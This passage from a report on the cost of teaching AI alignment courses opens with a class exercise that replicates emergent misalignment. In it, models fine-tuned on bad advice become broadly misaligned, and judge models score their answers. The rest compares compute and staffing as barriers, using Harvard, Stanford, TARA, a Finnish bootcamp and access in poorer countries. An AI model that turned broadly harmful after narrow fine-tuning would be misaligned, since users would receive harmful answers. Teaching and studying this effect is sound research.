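Students then ask the original model and both fine-tuned copies 60 questions unrelated to medicine, ten times each. The eight questions many studies use would be too few. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code scored zero on those eight even though they had become more discriminatory.

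Generating the answers takes another hour and a half of GPU time if each copy needs five minutes. Betley and colleagues published judge prompts that score alignment and coherence separately from 0 to 100. They discard answers that score below 50 for coherence and count the remaining answers as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment. Scoring all 10,800 answers costs about $1.35 with Claude Haiku 5.5 or $27 with Sonnet 5.5, assuming 600 tokens of input per call.

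With Haiku as the judge, the whole exercise costs $32 to $48. The same test on one 8B model would cost $8 to $12, so the comparison adds roughly $25 to $37.

A class can learn more from the same idea by dividing the work. If 18 groups take three seeds of each model and pool their results, the total cost is $97 to $145, compared with $138 to $207 if all 18 ran the 8B test separately. Pooling costs less because half the groups use a small model. In a class of 20 groups, the other two could grade 200 answers by hand to check the judge. When Li and colleagues did this, their judge's scores correlated with the human scores at only about 0.6.

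Groups with small models might not need to rent a GPU. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes settings for fine-tuning Qwen3 4B with its parameters stored in 4 bits, which should fit on a free T4 once students change the number format. Groups comparing results should all use the same precision, because otherwise quantization could also explain any difference between them. The paper also includes stricter judge prompts.

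The three seeds matter as much as the three families, because a class that ran only one seed per model could easily mistake chance for a difference between families. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, was significantly misaligned on one of Schreiber and Goldstein's seeds and not on the other.

| What the class finds | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All six models get worse on bad advice but not on good advice | The effect isn't peculiar to one family at these sizes | A different harmful dataset |
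| Only the larger models get worse | Size or general ability matters | A size in between, and whether the small models learned the bad advice at all |
| Both models in one family get worse and the others don't | Something about that family's training, or a learning rate that suits it better | The other families at a higher learning rate |
| Seeds of the same model disagree | The differences between models may be noise | More seeds before more models |
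| Good and bad advice cause similar damage | Fine-tuning itself harms the model | Coherence scores and a gentler training run |

Agreement among six models is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because developers train on much of the same web text and the class uses one dataset and one judge throughout. It is also little evidence about models above 200B, where Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code had the most consistent effect. A class with Tinker credits could add one bad-advice run and one control on Kimi-K3.1-Pro for about $45, roughly what the other six models cost together.

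## Who is left out, and whether compute is the reason

If a whole class can compare three model families for less than $150, computing may not be what keeps students out of alignment courses. Some people think it is, arguing that universities without GPUs or grants can't teach the practical side of the subject and that even rich ones have to turn students away. Others think staff are a bigger shortage than GPUs, because a course needs an instructor who knows alignment research, project mentors, and someone to fix broken accounts and machines. If they are right, donated GPUs will do little for a college where nobody can teach the course.

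### Two courses with more applicants than places

In 2025, 274 people filled out the interest form for Harvard's AI safety course, and 69 ended up taking it. (Harvard's official evaluation counts 65.) Only Harvard and MIT students could apply. Barak wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that enrollment was capped because a larger class would make discussion harder and because compute was limited.

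Stanford had a similar problem in spring 2026 with CS221M, a course on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. More than 200 people applied, far more than the instructors had expected. The instructors added places, but they were too short of course staff, project mentors and compute to add more.

These statements are the most direct evidence that compute limits enrollment. But Barak announced Harvard's cap in the summer, before anyone knew what students would spend, and most students later spent far less than the course allowed. Harvard had offered up to about $15,300 in total for 70 entry homeworks, 20 midterm projects and 23 final projects. If all 274 people had taken the course and spent as much as Bowie State's students did, the total would have been roughly the same, at $13,700 to $16,400. Harvard would also have needed about 16 teaching assistants instead of four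 to keep the same student-to-assistant ratio.

Neither case shows what happens at a poor university. Harvard could promise $500 for a final project, and everyone it turned away was already a student at one of the richest universities in the world. At a college that can't find $50 per student, compute might well be the first constraint.

### How much staff time a course takes

*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by head teaching assistant Rinberg, gives no total for the staff's hours but describes enough of their tasks for a rough estimate. Each final-project group had a required meeting with the staff, in most cases with Rinberg, who kept it to 30 minutes. At that length, one round for all 23 groups took nearly 12 hours. The staff also held extra office hours, wrote rubrics during the semester, and graded about 20 replications and 23 papers. At an hour each, the grading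 would take about 43 hours. Rinberg also collected a long list of project ideas from other researchers, and about five groups used an idea from it.

Students still wanted more attention. In Harvard's evaluation, they rated the course 4.43 out of 5 overall but only 3.59 for feedback on their work, and 9 of the 32 who answered that question called the feedback fair or unsatisfactory. The department's average for feedback was 3.68, so low feedback scores aren't unique to this course. One student wrote that a single "great, hardworking" teaching fellow had devised the assignments while the other staff were "rather tuned-out". Others found the comments on their projects thorough and specific.

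Rinberg expects later versions to take less time because the structure now exists. However, *I Made an AI Safety Fellowship* describes an eight-week course in Christchurch, New Zealand, that took about 150 hours of work for around nine students, or about 17 hours per student, even though it used BlueDot's existing materials.

A survey of American computing departments also points to a shortage of teachers. In it, 95 percent of respondents named a lack of available faculty as the top obstacle to offering more AI courses (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025, *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education*). The survey covered AI in general, and only 56 of 149 departments answered. All 149 were large, typically awarding more than 200 computing degrees a year, so the figure is weak evidence about small colleges.

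### What TARA and the Finnish bootcamp spent

Two programs outside universities show how the costs divide when money is tight. Both taught material from the ARENA training program.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks while keeping their jobs or studies. In *Help Launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Kyriacos planned for 25 people and requested the following amounts in US dollars.

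| Item | Planned cost | Per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | $5,915 | $237 |
| Rooms | $3,380 | $135 |
| Food | $3,169 | $127 |
| Google Colab credits | $2,438 | $98 |
| Total | $14,901 | $596 |

Compute made up 16 percent of the plan, and teaching assistants cost more than twice as much. At the Colab rates quoted earlier, $98 buys about 130 hours on an 80 GB A100, which is ample for the small exercises in this report.

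Gardner-Challis and Castaing report in *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* that the pilot cost A$18,880 for 21 participants, or A$899 each. The rooms were free, and the organizers volunteered or were paid from other grants, so the true staff cost was much higher. Each additional participant would have cost only A$382, until the group needed a second teaching assistant.

Nineteen of the 21 participants finished. On average, they put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum on their own at 42 percent. People who have just finished a program may overrate how much they needed it, but the estimate suggests that having a weekly meeting and someone to ask questions helped them a lot.

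The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp had 12 participants, who studied remotely for five weeks and then spent a week on projects in Finland. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* puts compute and API calls at €2,000, or €167 per person. Accommodation cost €3,500 and food €3,000.

Money limited this program. The first grant barely covered compute for ten people and a week's accommodation. About 80 people applied, and the organizers made 13 offers but would have liked to make more. During interviews, they considered whether candidates were willing to pay for their own flights to Finland, which would have favored people with savings. The organizers later received enough money to help with travel.

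The participants used rented machines from Runpod. One organizer, a mathematics PhD student, paid for them with their own money because the grant money wasn't available yet, and topped up the account a little at a time. The balance ran out overnight during the project week, and several people lost their runs and some data, though they recovered most of the work by renting extra machines. The organizers now recommend automatic billing, but that removes the limit a prepaid balance puts on charges from forgotten machines. Prepaying enough for the whole week and checking the balance every evening would address both risks.

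The same organizer was online for three to four hours a day during the remote phase, and both organizers were available from 9 to 5 during the project week. Assuming five-day weeks, that comes to 155 to 180 hours for 12 participants, not counting planning or interviews. The PhD student would probably have backed out if the workload had been clear at the start. Participants got a lot of help from language models, which replaced some of the teaching. Students who can afford a coding agent may need less help with debugging, but they still need someone to tell them whether their experiment makes sense.

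### Colleges that mainly teach

The most research-active universities in the US are called R1 universities. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities made up about 71 percent of users of shared national computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Their analysis of R1 spending covers 146 universities, a small minority of the more than 2,000 institutions that ACCESS has served.

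R1 universities employ more researchers, so some concentration is natural, and these figures don't cover classes. Still, making the machines free hasn't led universities to use them equally. Allen and Taufer think lack of time is part of the reason, since faculty with heavy teaching loads and little administrative support have to write their own applications.

Spending on computing research also varies among R1 universities. In fiscal 2024, the median R1 university spent $6.1 million in states that qualify for EPSCoR, an NSF program for places that have received less research funding, and $14.9 million in other states.

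Evidence from minority-serving institutions is thin. Cowit and colleagues held roundtables on AI teaching, grouped by type of institution so that people from R1 universities wouldn't dominate. Eight participants from minority-serving institutions discussed infrastructure, too few to represent all such institutions, along with eight from undergraduate colleges and seven from community colleges. Across all the roundtables, the needs included faculty with AI expertise, time for other faculty to learn it, computing, and technical support, with the worst gaps at smaller and poorer institutions. The roundtables therefore support both explanations, a lack of computing and a lack of faculty expertise and time. Meharry Medical College, a historically Black institution in Nashville, has its own high-performance computing division, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence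 Research* (2024).

Regional sharing can fill some of the hardware gap. The University of Florida lets faculty at other Florida colleges teach on its HiPerGator cluster for free, one semester at a time. In Memphis, the iTiger cluster serves a region where few institutions had strong GPU resources before it opened, according to *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025). The cluster's developers think access alone is not enough, because students at research universities learn to use clusters through projects and courses that teaching-focused colleges often lack.

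Germany has a similar divide. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* found clusters at 55 of 64 universities but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences, which focus more on teaching and professional training. Some of the others use machines elsewhere, as Esslingen's does through a network in its state. Paderborn and Fulda offer their retired clusters for teaching, which would be a cheap way to give a class some practice with job scripts.

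None of this evidence is about alignment courses. Nobody seems to have published a count of which colleges teach the subject, how many students they reject, or how many instructors gave up on a course and why. Harvard and Stanford published demand figures, but colleges that never offered a course have no applications to report. Even for computing research in general, Allen and Taufer found little systematic data on undergraduate and regional colleges. A short survey could ask instructors what they would do with $5,000 of compute and, separately, with a half-time teaching assistant, which would be more informative than another count of GPUs.

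### Where the world's AI computers are

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map the GPUs that public cloud companies rent out. Oxford research involving Lehdonvirta, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, counted 132 cloud hubs that could run AI work, including 26 in the US, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. Brazil had the only ones in South America, and South Africa had the only ones in Africa.

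New data centers may do little to change this. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) estimates that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region will host over 90 percent of leading companies' projected AI computing capacity. The Asia-Pacific region includes some very rich countries, so its share doesn't mean that GPUs are common in Nepal or Bangladesh.

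These maps matter less for coursework than for governments, which can regulate only the machines on their own territory. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) lists slow connections and the cost of moving data as problems of relying on foreign data centers. But a student's notebook sends a few lines of code, and the result may take minutes, so an extra fifth of a second of network delay hardly matters.

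Electricity is a more serious obstacle. Blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, and even South Africa has had scheduled power cuts. A laptop battery doesn't help if the router is off, so short jobs and frequent checkpoints matter even more there than in a class with reliable power.

Price is another obstacle. Three hours on a rented RTX 4090 cost $2.67 in both Boston and Dhaka, but that is a much larger share of a typical student's income in Dhaka.

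*Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) reports that students without suitable machines learn AI as mathematics and get little practice. One student blamed a late project on the lack of a decent computer and enough storage. Private universities can buy hardware with their own money, while public ones depend on officials and donors. The researchers attribute the shortage partly to funding decisions, including administrators' preference for some disciplines. A shortage of compute is therefore hard to separate from a shortage of people, since a university with no influential AI faculty may also have nobody to argue for GPUs.

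### Three students

The table compares what each arrangement requires. "Staff" means work that someone other than the student has to do.

| Arrangement | Country | Institution | Card or money up front | Waiting time | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free notebooks | No US requirement | Any or none | No, but Kaggle needs a phone number | None if a GPU is free | Someone to write and test the notebooks |
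| Money for each student | Depends on the funder | One with a budget, or none with an outside grant | Yes if the student claims it back, no with prepaid credits | Possibly weeks for repayment | Someone to approve budgets and process claims |
| Company credits | Varies; Codex credits are for the US and Canada | Usually a university or nonprofit | Sometimes a card | A week for Tinker, over four months at worst for OpenAI | An instructor to apply and manage accounts |
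| University and national computers | NAIRR Classroom requires everyone to be in the US | One with a cluster, or one that can support a NAIRR class | No | Varies on campus, up to almost four months for NAIRR | An instructor and local technical support |
| NDIF | US affiliation or collaborator under the planned rule | Any that meets the rule | No | No application for hosted models, but jobs queue | An instructor who knows PyTorch and NNsight |

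Suppose three students each want to run the patching exercise about users' opinions, suggested earlier for NDIF, first on Llama 3.1 8B and then on the 70B version.

The first student attends a large US research university with a cluster. The instructor has reserved GPUs, so the 8B experiment runs during the lab. The 70B model needs three 80 GB GPUs. If the cluster is full, the student can use NDIF or rent three A100s for three hours for about $19. All five arrangements are open to this student, and the most likely obstacle is getting a place in the course.

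The second student attends a small US college with no cluster, perhaps like the liberal arts college in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. The 8B model is too large for a free T4, so the student tests the code on a 3B model and then runs both Llama models on NDIF, without a card or an application. This student can do nearly all the same computing as the first, but the college may have nobody who can judge whether the patching result means anything. An instructor who wants a NAIRR allocation also has to write the proposal and arrange technical support on top of a full teaching load.

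The third student attends a public university in Dhaka. A free notebook can run the 3B version of the project, and Kaggle's two T4s can hold the 8B model if the student splits it between them. NAIRR is closed to this student, and so is NDIF under its planned rule, unless someone at a US institution agrees to collaborate. Renting a GPU requires a card that works for foreign payments. An outside grant could cover the cost, since BlueDot's *Grants* doesn't include Bangladesh in its list of countries where BlueDot can't send money.

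Compute is a barrier to the 70B experiment for the student in Dhaka, and the rules about nationality and payment make it worse. For the student at the small US college, the lack of a teacher is probably a larger problem than compute.

### Whether remote services narrow the gap

NDIF helps students at small colleges the most, because they get the same 70B model as people at Northeastern without owning a GPU. It could help even more in places with frequent power cuts, because a user can submit a job, lose the connection and collect the result later. But the planned US rule would exclude many of the students with the fewest alternatives.

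Well-connected courses also have better access to experts, an advantage that doesn't come from eligibility rules. Besides working with Northeastern's students, Bau, who directs NDIF, gave a guest lecture in Stanford's CS221M, where students could ask him about a confusing result. At Harvard, guest speakers whom Barak knew did much of the teaching, though Rinberg thinks a similar course would work well without famous speakers.

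The record of the national computers is a reason to doubt that open access alone will reach everyone. But NDIF may attract a wider group, since its hosted models don't require a proposal. NDIF could help settle the question by publishing its number of active users by type of institution, perhaps starting with its network of partner colleges.

Teaching can also be provided remotely. For its 2026 round, TARA planned to have each teaching assistant guide about 26 people in two cities online, and to provide free compute, study space and lunch, according to *Announcing TARA*. Applicants still had to live in a participating city. Several small colleges could similarly share an assistant and run their labs on NDIF or free notebooks. At the $237 per participant in TARA's original plan, a college with 15 students would pay about $3,600, more than their GPUs would cost but far less than a new faculty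 position.
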